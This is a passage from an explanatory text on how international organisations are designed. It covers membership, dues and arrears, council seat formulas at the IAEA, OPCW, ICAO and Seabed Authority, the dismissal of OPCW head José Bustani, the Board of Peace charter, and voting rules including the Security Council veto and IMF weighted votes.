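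Supporters of the vote can fairly say that UNESCO's members followed their own rules, and that a national parliament should not decide who joins an international organisation. Opponents could reply that most of the states that voted in favour would not have to replace the lost American dues. Palestinian leaders held back from applying to other agencies that depended on American dues. Palestine joined UNIDO in 2018, more than twenty years after the United States had left it.

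A statute cannot prevent a member from passing such a law, but UNESCO would have lost less than half as much if it had limited any one member's share to 10 per cent.

### Taking part without full membership

Organisations often need to involve outsiders who cannot be given a vote or whom members do not want to give one. The most limited option is observer status, which normally lets an outsider attend and speak. Article 12 of the OECD's convention goes slightly further, letting the Council invite governments and organisations to take part in OECD activities on whatever terms it chooses. Observers may also have to pay. The UN Committee on Contributions recommended that the Holy See and Palestine each pay half of what a member of their means would owe, which is about $190,000 a year for Palestine.

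**The European Union in the FAO.** EU countries have transferred to the Union their power to regulate subjects such as fisheries, so their ministers cannot promise much on those subjects. In 1991 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) amended its constitution to admit organisations like the Union as members. The Union cannot sit on FAO bodies with limited seats, and it pays only the administrative cost of its membership. Before each meeting, it declares which items fall within its powers and which fall within those of its member states. If the Union votes on an item, it casts as many votes as it has member states entitled to vote at that meeting, at most 27, and those states do not vote. This prevents double voting but leads to disputes over who has the power to act. In 1996 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the member states should not have voted on an FAO agreement on fishing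 vessels, because the subject fell mainly within the Union's powers.

**Companies in the ITU.** The International Telecommunication Union sets technical standards and allocates radio frequencies. Several hundred companies and other bodies belong to one or more of its three sectors, normally with their government's approval. These sector members send engineers to study groups, propose standards and sometimes chair the groups. They have much of the relevant knowledge and much of the equipment that has to work together. They cannot vote at the conferences where states amend the constitution, elect the leadership or agree on radio rules. The ITU gains their expertise and some money, since a company in the standards sector pays at least 31,800 Swiss francs a year. Critics point out that a large company can afford to send many more people than a small country can, and that whoever drafts a standard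 has usually decided most of it before anybody votes.

**Workers and employers in the ILO.** The International Labour Organization gives non-governmental delegates full votes. Each member state sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the annual conference. They vote individually, so a country's worker delegate can oppose its government. A new labour convention needs two thirds of the votes, so governments cannot pass one alone, and employers and workers together can block one.

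A government might send a worker who will not oppose it. The ILO's constitution therefore requires it to choose delegates in agreement with the country's most representative organisations, and the conference can reject a delegate by a two-thirds vote. If a country sends an employer but no worker, the employer may speak but not vote. These rules depend on free unions. The ILO has argued since the 1920s about delegates from countries without them, and has never found a complete answer. The system also works because employment has two clearly organised sides. In a field with many affected groups, founders would first have to decide who represents each one.

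The Organisation of Southern Cooperation's *Constitutive Charter* (2020) created a body for education. The charter needed acceptance by ten states to enter into force and has been in force since May 2021. Civil society organisations and academic institutions can become associate members if a simple majority of the states present and voting approves. Associate members pay a fixed yearly fee, report every year on their activities and send two delegates, while states may send five. They can vote on recommendations but not on conventions, which two thirds of the states must approve.

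The idea is sensible, since a recommendation binds nobody and a university may know more about teaching than a foreign ministry. However, the counting rule is risky because a recommendation needs only a majority of states and associates counted together, and the charter does not limit the number of associates. With ten states and fifteen associates, the associates could pass a recommendation that every state opposed. Requiring a majority in each group would prevent this.

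Associate status can also be a step towards full membership. In 2010 CERN created two kinds for states, one for those that want to remain associates and one for those preparing to become full members. The second kind lets existing members see how a candidate behaves before they decide whether to admit it.

### How the United Nations divides its costs

The UN Charter obliges members to pay but leaves the amounts to the General Assembly, which reviews them every three years. The principle is capacity to pay. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments* (2024) sets the shares for 2025 to 2027 in several steps:

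1. Start with each country's gross national income, averaged over periods of three and six years, at market exchange rates in most cases.
2. Make a deduction for countries with heavy foreign debt.
3. Make a second deduction for countries whose income per person is below the world average. The reduction is 80 per cent of the gap, and richer countries absorb the difference.
4. Apply a minimum of 0.001 per cent, a maximum of 0.01 per cent for the least developed countries and a ceiling of 22 per cent for everyone.

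Suppose a country earns 2 per cent of the world's income, has little debt, and has an income per person that is half the world average. The gap is 50 per cent, and 80 per cent of that is 40 per cent, so the country's share of world income is reduced by 40 per cent, from 2 to 1.2 per cent. Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026), which summarises a report by the US Congress's research service, puts the UN's regular budget for 2026 at $3.45 billion. On that budget the country would owe about $41 million instead of $69 million, before any small changes from the last step.

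The amounts owed range from about $34,500 for Tuvalu to about $759 million for the United States. Six countries (the United States, China, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and France) together pay 62 per cent of the total.

The ceiling on a member's share of the United Nations budget affects only the United States, whose share would otherwise be higher. It was 25 per cent until the end of 2000, when the General Assembly lowered it under pressure from the US Congress, which had made payment of old debts conditional on a reduction. Other members pay the difference, and some resent it. But a ceiling also protects the organisation from depending too much on one member. For this reason, the Swedish prime minister, Olof Palme, proposed in 1985 that it be lowered to 10 per cent. The United States was reluctant to lose influence, and other members did not want to pay more.

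Many agencies use the UN's scale of assessments, adjusted to their own membership. UNIDO has 173 members but not the United States, so it raises most of the remaining rates until they cover the whole budget. This would take one member, evidently China, above the 22 per cent ceiling, so UNIDO caps that member's rate and spreads the excess among others. Using the UN's scale saves a new organisation a long negotiation, but it also brings in the UN's disputes and means that members pay more when a large state stays out.

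The ITU lets each state choose how many units it will pay, which avoids disputes about fairness but makes income depend on goodwill. CERN bases contributions on national income and charges late joiners a special contribution towards equipment that earlier members have already paid for. This charge gives states less reason to delay joining until the risky early years are over. It also reduces existing members' bills, which gives them a reason to welcome newcomers.

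### Members that do not pay

Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member two years behind with its dues loses its vote, but the General Assembly can make an exception if the member failed to pay for reasons beyond its control. The IAEA, CERN and the Organisation of Southern Cooperation have very similar rules. The sanction is automatic as written, but the Assembly avoided applying it in the 1960s dispute over peacekeeping costs.

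The rule works well when members simply forget to pay, but it works badly against a large member with a grievance, because a government can pay just enough to stay below the limit. In September 2026 the United States, which was at risk of losing its vote in 2027, paid $725 million towards the regular budget. It still owed $1.312 billion on that budget but was no longer at risk, according to a UN spokesman quoted by the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). Legis1 puts the total American debt, including peacekeeping, at $4.26 billion at the end of that month. Some of this debt comes from a disagreement about the peacekeeping rate. The UN charges the United States 26.15 per cent of peacekeeping costs, while a 1994 law forbids the US government to pay more than 25 per cent.

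Badly drafted financial rules can make late payment more damaging. At the end of a budget period, the United Nations had to return unspent money to its members even if they had never paid it in. As cash ran short, the UN spent less and so owed larger refunds, which it did not have the money to pay. The General Assembly changed this rule on 30 June 2026, according to Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026). Human Rights Watch welcomed some relief in *United Nations Funding Crisis and Human Rights* (2026) but found that severe funding problems remained.

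A drafter can improve on Article 19. Members could lose their vote after one year in arrears, or lose more of their voting power as their debt grows. The statute could also suspend a debtor's right to sit on the council or to have its nationals appointed to senior posts. None of these penalties will force a great power to pay. A reserve fund worth several months' spending, which members pay into when they join, is probably more useful than a harsher penalty.

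### Voluntary money and the WHO

An organisation can spend dues on what its members have jointly decided, but donors usually specify how their voluntary contributions are used. Voluntary contributions are the WHO's main source of income, and in 2020 and 2021 donors restricted 88 per cent of them to particular projects. The agency could therefore have ample funds for polio but too little to pay the staff who watch for new outbreaks.

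Members have begun to reduce the WHO's dependence on donors' wishes by raising their dues. In May 2025 the WHO's assembly raised dues by 20 per cent, the second such increase in a row, and approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027. That was a fifth less than the secretariat had first planned, because the United States had announced that it would leave. Dues nominally make up about a third of the new budget, or about a quarter without the American share. Wiredesk's *US begins process to pay $725m to UN* (2026) reports that the US departure forced the WHO to cut a quarter of its staff. The higher dues could not make up for the loss of a member that was also the agency's largest donor.

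To limit donors' influence, the charter of the Organisation of Southern Cooperation caps money from private persons and non-governmental institutions at 10 per cent of the budget in total and 2.5 per cent for any single contribution, unless the assembly makes an exception. The WHO could not have followed such a rule, since the Gates Foundation alone has supplied around a tenth of its money. The cap also does not cover governments, whose earmarked gifts can distort priorities just as much. A new organisation might instead require every donor to add a fixed percentage for general costs, and let the council refuse any gift that does not fit the agreed programme.

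### Universal or selective membership

The best argument for universal membership is that a virus, a polluting factory or an unsafe ship can do harm whether or not its home country has joined. Factories and ships may even move to non-member states to escape the rules. Universal bodies also get information from everywhere, which is why the WHO wants even badly governed countries as members. States also accept rules more readily when they helped write them.

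An organisation that selects its members can ask more of them. The OECD's members argued in 2017 that their organisation "need not be universal to be effective", because its influence came from the quality of its work. They decide by consensus, share comparable data and criticise one another's policies in detail, which is easier among 35 governments than among 190. Selection also gives members leverage over candidates, which will change their laws to gain admission, but members lose most of that leverage once a state has joined.

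A selective body runs into difficulty when it writes rules for everyone. The OECD did this with international tax, and its expertise did not make up for its limited membership. It later invited outsiders into a wider group, which more than 140 countries and territories joined, nominally on an equal footing. Many developing countries still felt that they had come late to somebody else's project, and in 2023 African states led the UN General Assembly to start work on a separate tax convention.

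Founders should therefore consider how much harm a state could do from outside the organisation. If it could do very little, as with a physics laboratory, they can choose their partners and set demanding terms. If one outsider could undo the work of all the members, the statute should be open to every state that accepts its obligations, with no veto on admission. The founders can still write strict duties into the statute, as the IAEA's founders did for states that receive its assistance.

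## Designing the organs and sharing out the seats

A plenary of 180 governments that meets once a year cannot supervise inspectors or respond to an emergency between sessions. Founders therefore give much of the everyday power to a council and a secretariat, and states that accepted equal membership then compete for seats on the council.

### Which organ has the last word

The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies that states destroy their chemical weapons and make no new ones, both have a plenary, a council and a secretariat, but they rank them differently. The IAEA Statute gives the agency's functions to its council, the Board of Governors, which also controls the Director General. The plenary, called the General Conference, holds elections and approves certain decisions, but otherwise mostly makes recommendations. It can return the budget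 to the Board with comments but cannot rewrite it. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII* instead makes the plenary the "principal organ". The OPCW's Conference can issue guidelines to the secretariat and to the Executive Council, which must follow the Conference's decisions.

The IAEA Statute does not state whether the General Conference or the Board ranks higher, and members still argue about it. According to *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board drawn from the agency's archives, many states at the 1956 negotiations wanted the Conference to rank above the Board. From 2015 Iran complained that the Conference had become subordinate to a Board with a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership", while the United Kingdom called the Board the agency's "highest policy-making body". The dispute has done limited harm, because the Statute assigns most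 concrete tasks to a named organ. The UN Charter, by contrast, left two organs with overlapping powers over peacekeeping, and members refused to pay for it.

Unwritten understandings about seats have caused more trouble. Three of the ten elected seats on the first IAEA Board had no fixed region. South Africa later said the negotiators had privately agreed to give one of them to Africa and the Middle East, but Morocco stood for it in 1957 and lost. In 1961 the General Conference agreed to add two seats and write regional quotas into the Statute, yet at the same session it again elected no African state. The Board then let Ghana and Tunisia attend without a vote, which some members called "second-class membership". The new quotas took effect in 1963.

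### Four seat formulas

The table also covers the councils of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets standards for air travel, and the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining of the ocean floor beyond national limits.

| Council | Total seats | Seats for capacity or interest | Other seats | Who decides which states qualify | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
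| IAEA | 35 | 13 for the most advanced in atomic technology | 22 elected by region | The outgoing Board, for the 13 | One year for the 13, two for the rest |
| OPCW | 41 | 16 for the largest chemical industries | 25 by region, one of them rotating | Regional groups, using published data | Two years |
| ICAO | 36 | Usually 11 for air transport and 12 for navigation facilities | Usually 13 for regional balance | The plenary, by voting | Three years |
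| Seabed Authority | 36 | 12 for consumers, investors and exporters, and 6 for developing states with special interests | 18 for regional balance | The plenary, from lists that the secretariat prepares | Four years |

The IAEA's outgoing Board first designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes producing uranium and other source materials. It then adds the most advanced member from any of the eight areas not represented among the ten, which in practice means three more states. The General Conference elects five members from Latin America, four each from Western Europe and Africa, three from Eastern Europe, two from the Middle East and South Asia, and one each from the Far East and from South East Asia and the Pacific. Two further seats move among the African and Asian areas. The Board can designate the same states every year, but holders of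 the 20 fixed regional seats cannot stand again immediately.

The OPCW divides its seats by region and reserves some in each region for the countries with the largest chemical industries. Africa has nine seats (three reserved), Asia nine (four), Eastern Europe five (one), Latin America and the Caribbean seven (three), and Western Europe and other states ten (five). The last seat alternates between Asia and Latin America and the Caribbean. Each region chooses its candidates, and the Conference elects them.

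Article 50 of the 1944 Chicago Convention requires the ICAO Council to adequately represent states of chief importance in air transport, states that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and every major region, but it does not fix the number of seats for each category. The International Maritime Organization divides its 40 Council seats similarly. According to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus among 20 states elected to IMO Council* (2025), ten go to the states with the greatest interest in providing shipping services.

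**Seabed Authority.** The founders expected states to have opposing interests, since a country that exports copper from its own mines could lose money if seabed mining lowers the price. The International Seabed Authority's *The Council* sets out five groups:

- **Group A:** four states that account for more than 2 per cent of world consumption or net imports of the metals concerned. Eastern Europe's largest economy has a right to one of these seats, and so does the state that had the world's largest economy when the law of the sea convention entered into force.
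- **Group B:** four of the eight states that have invested most in seabed mining.
- **Group C:** four major net exporters of the same metals from mines on their own territory, including at least two developing states whose economies depend on them.
- **Group D:** six developing states with special interests, such as island, landlocked or very populous countries.
- **Group E:** eighteen states that give the whole Council a fair regional balance.

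The second reserved seat in Group A was for the United States, which has never joined. Italy holds it now and would give it up if the United States became a member. The regions' agreed shares add up to 37 seats, one too many, so the regions other than Eastern Europe take turns giving one up. The region that gives up a seat sends a delegate who cannot vote.

### Who is "most advanced"?

The IAEA's founders left the phrase undefined, so the sitting members decide whether they still qualify. In 1956 Egypt wanted countries that claimed nuclear superiority to prove it. A working group in 1988 tried dividing the seats by six measures, including population, nuclear power, research capability and financial contributions, and reported "the futility of adopting any single factor". In the 1990s an expert group largely agreed on a list of criteria but, as Mayhew records, could not agree on how to weight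 them.

An undefined standard leaves room for political judgement. In 1977 the Board gave Africa's designated seat to Egypt instead of South Africa, which had a far larger nuclear industry but was under apartheid. The same flexibility helped China. When China joined in 1984, the Board agreed "unanimously and even without any discussion" to recommend an additional designated seat. China sat on the Board from that year, although the amendment adding the seat did not take effect until 1990. By 1984, requests for more elected seats had been stuck for seven years. The Board made room for China, which everyone recognised as a new power, without removing any of the nine states already counted as most advanced.

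Published data can make the choice less arbitrary. For the 2026 election, the International Seabed Authority (2026) used trade and mining statistics to calculate that China accounted for about half of world consumption of the four metals concerned. It had no comparable figures for investment. It wrote to the states on its list of investors, received three replies by mid-June and left the list as it had been since 1995. The list has 18 names, although the rule refers to the eight largest investors. South Korea holds a Group B seat but was not among the eight agreed in 1995. It may well belong there now, but the list contains no investment figures to confirm this.

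Even good data do not guarantee a seat. The OPCW's industrial seats go to the states with the largest chemical industries only "as a rule", and regions may consider other factors. Russia has Eastern Europe's largest chemical industry, but it lost its seat in a vote in November 2023, and the OPCW's *Executive Council* lists no Russian member for 2024–25. Russia also lost its seat in the top category of ICAO's council in 2022. Both votes followed the invasion of Ukraine. Their supporters think a council should be able to exclude a state that breaks basic rules, but a council that needs a state's cooperation may find it harder to get after voting that state out.

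Regional quotas also require someone to decide which region each state belongs to. At the IAEA, the regional groups decide this themselves and need not admit any state. In 2023, Kazakhstan circulated a list of 17 member states that belonged to no group and so could not be elected to the Board. Kazakhstan had sought admission to a group for about 30 years, and it joined the Far East group only after announcing in 2025 that it would stand against the Philippines for that group's seat. A statute can avoid this problem by listing every member's region in an annex and giving the plenary the power to assign new members to a region.

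### The secretariat and its head

The IAEA's Board appoints the Director General for four years, with the General Conference's approval, and the Statute sets no limit on reappointment. The OPCW's Conference appoints its Director-General on the Council's recommendation, also for four years, and can renew the appointment only once. A head who wants another term has a reason to please powerful members. In 2005 the United States tried to prevent a third term for the IAEA's Mohamed ElBaradei, who had disputed its claims about Iraq's nuclear programme, but found little support. A single term of six or seven years would remove this incentive, though a poorly chosen head would stay in office longer.

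To protect staff independence, both statutes bar staff from seeking or accepting instructions from any government and commit governments not to try to influence them. Recruiters must put competence and integrity first and consider geographical balance second. Neither text explains how members can remove the head, a gap the OPCW faced in 2002 when its member states voted to dismiss Director-General José Bustani.

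### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first Director-General in May 1997. Three years later the Conference renewed his appointment by acclamation until May 2005. In February 2002 the United States, a major contributor to the budget, asked him to resign, and it later publicly accused him of managing finances poorly, lacking transparency and damaging staff morale. Bustani has since said that the real US objection was to his efforts to bring Iraq into the convention. Iraq's membership would have allowed OPCW inspections there while the United States was preparing for war.

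On 21 March the United States asked the Executive Council to pass a motion of no confidence in Bustani. The motion received 17 votes in favour and five against, with 18 abstentions, but failed because the Council needs two thirds of all its members, or 28 votes. The United States then asked for a special session of the Conference, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions. The Conference needs two thirds of the members present and voting, so the abstentions did not count. Each vote would have had the opposite result under the other body's rule.

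Bustani complained to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears staff disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that its head was not a staff member and that the dismissal was a political decision, which the tribunal could not review. The tribunal rejected both arguments in *Judgment No. 2232* of July 2003, holding that ending an official's appointment early is an administrative act even when the motives are political.

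The judges accepted that the Conference had met lawfully and had broad powers over the secretariat. But the Conference gave no reason for dismissing Bustani beyond a "lack of confidence" in him. The judges reasoned that officials would be exposed to political pressure if the body that appointed them had "unfettered discretion" to dismiss them. Grave misconduct might justify dismissal in exceptional cases, but only if the accused could first present a defence to an independent and impartial body.

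The ILO Administrative Tribunal set the dismissal aside and ordered the OPCW to pay Bustani his salary up to May 2005, less what he had already received on leaving, plus €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million for the injury, which he planned to give to the OPCW's aid programme for developing countries. He did not ask for his job back, and his successor had been in office for almost a year, so the ruling did not undo the change of leadership the United States had wanted.

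The judgment is open to criticism. *Casenote*, a commentary on the case, stresses that the head of an organisation is more than an employee, which complicates any review of a decision by the plenary. Members can hardly work with a head whom most of them distrust, and a court is poorly placed to judge trust. However, the ruling does not prevent founders from writing a removal clause. Such a clause could list the grounds for removal and require both a hearing before an independent panel and the votes of two thirds of all members, so that a government could not get the head dismissed by persuading others to abstain.

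### Power concentrated in a chair

An OPCW Director-General lost office in a month, but members of the Board of Peace cannot remove its chairman at all under its 2026 charter. The UN Security Council approved a body of that name in November 2025 to oversee post-war Gaza until the end of 2027. *Full text*, published by Magid, reproduces the charter that the United States sent to invited governments in January 2026. The charter does not mention Gaza. It creates an international organisation to secure peace in any area "affected or threatened by conflict" and names Donald Trump as its first chairman.

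A state can join only if the chairman invites it. Its membership lasts no more than three years from the charter's entry into force, unless he renews it, so a state that joins late gets a shorter first term. The limit does not apply to a state that pays more than $1 billion in cash during the first year. The chairman can remove any member, including one that has paid this sum, unless two thirds of the members object. He can also dissolve the organisation whenever he thinks it appropriate, and he must renew it by the end of each odd-numbered year or it dissolves automatically.

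Each member has one vote, but a majority decision needs the chairman's approval. He selects the Executive Board, can dismiss its members and can veto its decisions at any time. Amendments need his confirmation, and he has the final say on what the charter means. That last power matters because one article has the members vote on creating subsidiary bodies, while another gives the chairman "exclusive authority" to create them.

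The chairman chooses his own successor. He leaves office only if he resigns or the Executive Board, whose members he can dismiss, unanimously finds him incapacitated. A US official quoted by The Globe Post (2026) confirmed that Trump could remain chairman after his presidency, although a later president could appoint a different US representative.

The charter's preamble sets out the supporters' case, calling for a "more nimble and effective" body and the courage to depart from institutions that have often failed. In a war zone, one person who can decide quickly may achieve more than a council that cannot agree. Supporters can also point out that every member joins by choice, can leave at once and need not take part in any mission.

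Critics see the Board of Peace as a rival to the United Nations that depends on one man. Middle East Eye's *The Full Text of Trump's 'Board of Peace' Charter* (2026) concluded that the organisation could supplant the UN, and The Washington Stand reported that some European countries had declined to join. The payment clause also lets rich states buy a more secure seat than poor states can afford.

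The right to leave protects members, but not people in the territories where the Board works, who can neither vote nor withdraw. The organisation's reliability also depends on one person's health and opinions, so governments that lend it troops or money for ten years cannot know whether it will exist in three. The International Law Commission's drafting committee wanted an international organisation to have a will distinct from its members', but it is hard to see how the Board's could be separate from its chairman's.

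### Inspectors and experts

A council can weaken an inspection by stopping it, rewriting the report or ignoring the result, and a statute needs a separate defence against each.

The OPCW's rules make it hard to block an inspection. Any member can request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another, which goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council, or 31 members, vote against it. But no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years, partly for fear of retaliation, so the rule remains largely untested.

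The IAEA Statute requires inspectors to report violations to the Director General, who "shall thereupon transmit the report" to the Board. The Board must inform all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly of any non-compliance it finds, but the Statute sets no deadline for that finding. The agency reported in November 2003 that Iran had hidden nuclear work for many years, but the Board did not declare Iran non-compliant until September 2005 and did not report it to the Security Council until February 2006. A deadline would have shortened the delay, though some members wanted time for negotiations.

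Managers can also change a report before governments see it. After a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma in 2018, two former OPCW inspectors alleged that the organisation had suppressed their doubts about the evidence, but the Director-General stood by the report's conclusions. The Chemical Weapons Convention's article on the organisation has no procedure for disagreements among inspectors, so the argument took place through leaked documents.

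Expert bodies face similar pressures. Members of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board serve as individuals, and the Director-General appoints them for their expertise after consulting governments. The Seabed Authority's Legal and Technical Commission has more influence. According to the research institute IISD, the Commission and the Council are the main bodies negotiating the rules for seabed mining, while the plenary is less involved.

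At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, governments approve the summary of each report line by line. In 2014 they removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the material stayed in the full report. Line-by-line approval is valuable because it makes it difficult for governments to disown the findings, but it should not extend to the evidence itself. A statute can require that inspectors' and experts' full reports go to all members at the same time, with any dissenting views attached. It can also let governments add comments without changing the text.

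### Signs of a weak design

A formula that names states or fixes a list gives new powers no way to gain a seat. The first IAEA Statute reserved two seats for uranium producers from a list of four: Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal. Belgium's uranium came mostly from the Congo, which became independent in 1960, but the category survived until an amendment took effect in 1973. In 1982 Spain proposed a formula that would have added seats as membership grew and designated states by their verified nuclear generating capacity. It failed, partly because other governments feared that a larger Board would find it harder to agree. An IAEA amendment to enlarge the Board, adopted in 1999, is still not in force. The OPCW's rules are more modest than Spain's formula and let the Conference review the Council's composition if a majority of the Council asks. Founders could make such a review compulsory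 every ten years, since sitting members have little reason to request one.

A statute can make the head of an organisation too easy or too hard to remove. If "lack of confidence" is sufficient grounds, the largest contributor can threaten any head who displeases it. If only the head can decide to go, members have no remedy except to leave or stop paying. Omitting a removal rule is also risky, because members will improvise a procedure during a dispute.

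A body without a permanent council or a strong secretariat may be unable to act when a dispute arises between meetings. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has conferences of its parties and a very small support staff, but no council or inspectorate. When Russia accused the United States and Ukraine in 2022 of running illegal biological laboratories, the parties had to call a special consultative meeting, which ended that September without an agreed conclusion. The convention leaves investigations to the UN Security Council, which rejected Russia's request for one that November. The OPCW's Council, by contrast, holds three regular sessions a year and can meet at any time between them. WAICO's founders created two organs instead of the usual three, so they also had to decide who would act between meetings.

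## Choosing voting rules

A voting rule must specify how many votes each member has, what share of the votes a decision needs and which votes count towards the total. Drafters usually argue most about how many votes each member has. They pay less attention to which votes count, although this decided whether José Bustani kept his job at the OPCW.

### One state, one vote

In most plenaries every state has one vote. If all 193 members of the UN General Assembly vote, a simple majority is 97 and a two-thirds majority is 129. Equal votes are easy to count and follow from the legal equality of states. They also give Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, the same weight as India, with 1.4 billion. The 129 least populous members could pass any resolution, though they have less than a tenth of the world's people.

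The next choice is which members to count when calculating the majority. Suppose an organisation has 100 members and its rule requires a two-thirds majority. Eighty members attend a meeting, where 60 vote yes or no and 20 abstain.

| Two thirds of | Yes votes needed | Effect of abstaining | Effect of staying away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members present and voting | 40 | None | None |
| Members present | 54 | Same as voting no | None |
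| All members | 67 | Same as voting no | Same as voting no |

Under the last rule the proposal fails even if all 60 voters support it.

The General Assembly counts only members present and voting, and treats those that abstain as not voting. In April 2022 it suspended Russia from the UN Human Rights Council by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions. The motion needed 78 votes, two thirds of the 117 cast, and passed with the support of fewer than half the members. A two-thirds rule based on all members would have required 129. The only minimum is the quorum, which requires a majority of members to be present for a decision. In theory, a resolution could therefore pass with one vote in favour if 97 members attended and 96 abstained.

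Counting only the votes cast helps an organisation to act, because a government that dislikes a proposal but does not want a quarrel can abstain without counting against it. This suits routine business, but a majority of all members is safer for decisions that members will find hard to reverse.

### Unanimity, consensus and a vote in reserve

Unanimity gives every member a veto. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, required it for most decisions. In October 1931 its Council voted 13 to 1 for a resolution calling on Japan to withdraw its troops in Manchuria, but Japan's own vote defeated it. In February 1933 the League's Assembly adopted a report against Japan by 42 votes to 1, under a procedure that did not count the votes of the parties to a dispute. A month later Japan announced that it was leaving the League.

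Unanimity quickly becomes harder to reach as membership grows. If each member independently has a 99 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all of them accept is 74 per cent with 30 members and 19 per cent with 166, the number in the World Trade Organization (WTO). These figures are only a rough guide, because governments bargain and follow their allies. The OECD softens its unanimity rule by letting a member abstain, in which case the decision applies to everyone else.

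Consensus is slightly easier to reach than unanimity, since only a formal objection prevents it. Under the WTO's founding agreement the objector must be at the meeting, so an absent government cannot block a decision, and one that attends must object in front of the others. This disadvantages small states, because some have no permanent office in Geneva and cannot follow every meeting.

Many statutes require members to seek consensus first and allow a vote if talks fail. Members that expect to lose the vote then have a reason to settle, and those that expect to win have a reason to make concessions, because an agreed decision is easier to carry out. But this works only if members believe a vote could happen. The WTO agreement allows members to take most decisions by a majority of the votes cast, with one vote per member, but they have almost never done so since 1995.

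Drafters can also let a decision take effect unless enough members object. Under the GATT, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the report against it. Under WTO rules, a report takes effect unless every member present, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The OPCW's rule on challenge inspections follows the same principle.

### The Security Council veto

Article 27 of the UN Charter gives each of the Security Council's 15 members one vote. Procedural decisions need nine votes in favour. All other decisions also need nine, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block them by voting no. A permanent member can abstain without blocking a proposal, but abstentions can still defeat it because it needs nine votes in favour however many members abstain. In December 2014 a draft resolution on ending Israel's occupation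 of Palestinian territory received eight votes in favour and two against, with five abstentions. The United States voted no, but the draft would have failed anyway because it was one vote short. For the same reason, any seven of the ten elected members can defeat a proposal by not voting for it.

The founders argued that the great powers would not have joined without the veto, and that a Council which ordered force against one of them would be starting a world war. This is a serious argument for a veto over military action, but a much weaker one for a veto over other decisions, such as admitting members or condemning an invasion. In February 2022, 11 of the Council's 15 members supported a resolution deploring Russia's attack on Ukraine, but Russia vetoed it. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only in votes on peaceful settlement, and the Council has rarely applied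 the rule.

The General Assembly has reduced the effect of the veto. Since 1950 it has claimed the right to recommend action when the Security Council is deadlocked, and since April 2022 it has met to debate each veto within ten working days. A permanent member now has to explain its veto in public, but the veto still blocks action by the Council.

### Votes by money: the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial difficulty, gives more votes to members that put in more money. Each member has a quota, which is the sum it subscribes and which depends mainly on the size of its economy. The IMF measures quotas in special drawing rights (SDRs), a unit whose value comes from a basket of currencies. A member's votes are the sum of two parts:

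votes = basic votes + (quota in SDRs ÷ 100,000)

Every IMF member has the same number of basic votes, and together these make up 5.502 per cent of all votes, according to the IMF's quota table (2010). Total quotas of about SDR 477 billion give 4.77 million quota votes, which make up the other 94.498 per cent. There are therefore about 5.05 million votes in all, of which roughly 278,000 are basic votes, or about 1,454 for each of the 191 members.

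| Member | Quota (SDR million) | Quota votes | Basic votes | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 82,994.2 | 829,942 | about 1,454 | 16.5% |
| China | 30,482.9 | 304,829 | about 1,454 | 6.1% |
| Tuvalu | 2.5 | 25 | about 1,454 | 0.03% |

Each member of the International Monetary Fund has basic votes in addition to those based on its quota. Basic votes make up nearly all of Tuvalu's votes but a tiny share of the United States' votes. The founders gave each member 250, which together made up about 11 per cent of all votes in 1945. That share fell to about 2 per cent as quotas grew and the 250 stayed fixed. A reform agreed in 2008 tripled basic votes and set them as a fixed percentage of all votes. A drafter who wants to protect small members should therefore write a percentage into the statute, since inflation and growth will reduce the weight of a fixed number.

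Many decisions at the International Monetary Fund, including most loans, need only a majority of the votes cast. The most important ones need 85 per cent of all votes, and an amendment to the founding statute also needs the support of three fifths of the members. The United States holds 16.5 per cent of the votes, so it can block any proposal that needs 85 per cent, although the statute does not name it or grant it a veto. Amendments needed 80 per cent when the American share was above 20 per cent, and members raised the threshold to 85 per cent in the 1970s as that share declined. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) says the United States chose to let its share shrink so that others could join and its own costs could fall, while protecting its veto.

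A pending increase in IMF quotas shows the effect of the threshold. In December 2023 the IMF's governors approved raising every quota by half, which would leave voting shares unchanged, according to Central Banking's *IMF members approve 50% increase in quotas*. The increase takes effect only when members with 85 per cent of quotas consent. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) records that 132 members with 72.78 per cent had consented by 29 October 2025. The United States, which holds about 17.4 per cent, had not, and the other members together hold only 82.6 per cent. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa had all consented, but their combined 14.82 per cent would have been too small to block the increase. In May 2026 the board moved the deadline for consent to 15 November, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase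 Quotas* (2026). In October the IMF still listed the American quota at its old level.

The veto can only be used to block decisions. The Bretton Woods Project (2020), a group that monitors the IMF and the World Bank, reports that the IMF's executive board usually decides by consensus and keeps voting to a minimum. Some substantive issues need less than 85 per cent, although the group says they all need that much. For example, the board could extend the deadline for the quota increase by a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could not have stopped the extension alone.

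Weighted votes give the members that supply the money a reason to supply it, and a fund that its creditors distrusted would soon have little to lend. But the weights go out of date, and the members that gain from them can block a correction. The Congressional Research Service calculates that China's share of the world economy rose from 3.6 per cent in 2000 to 17.7 per cent in 2024, but China has only about 6 per cent of the IMF's votes. Its dissatisfaction was one reason it led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has 26.4 per cent of the votes. That bank's most important decisions need 75 per cent, so China has the same kind of veto there as the United States has in the IMF.

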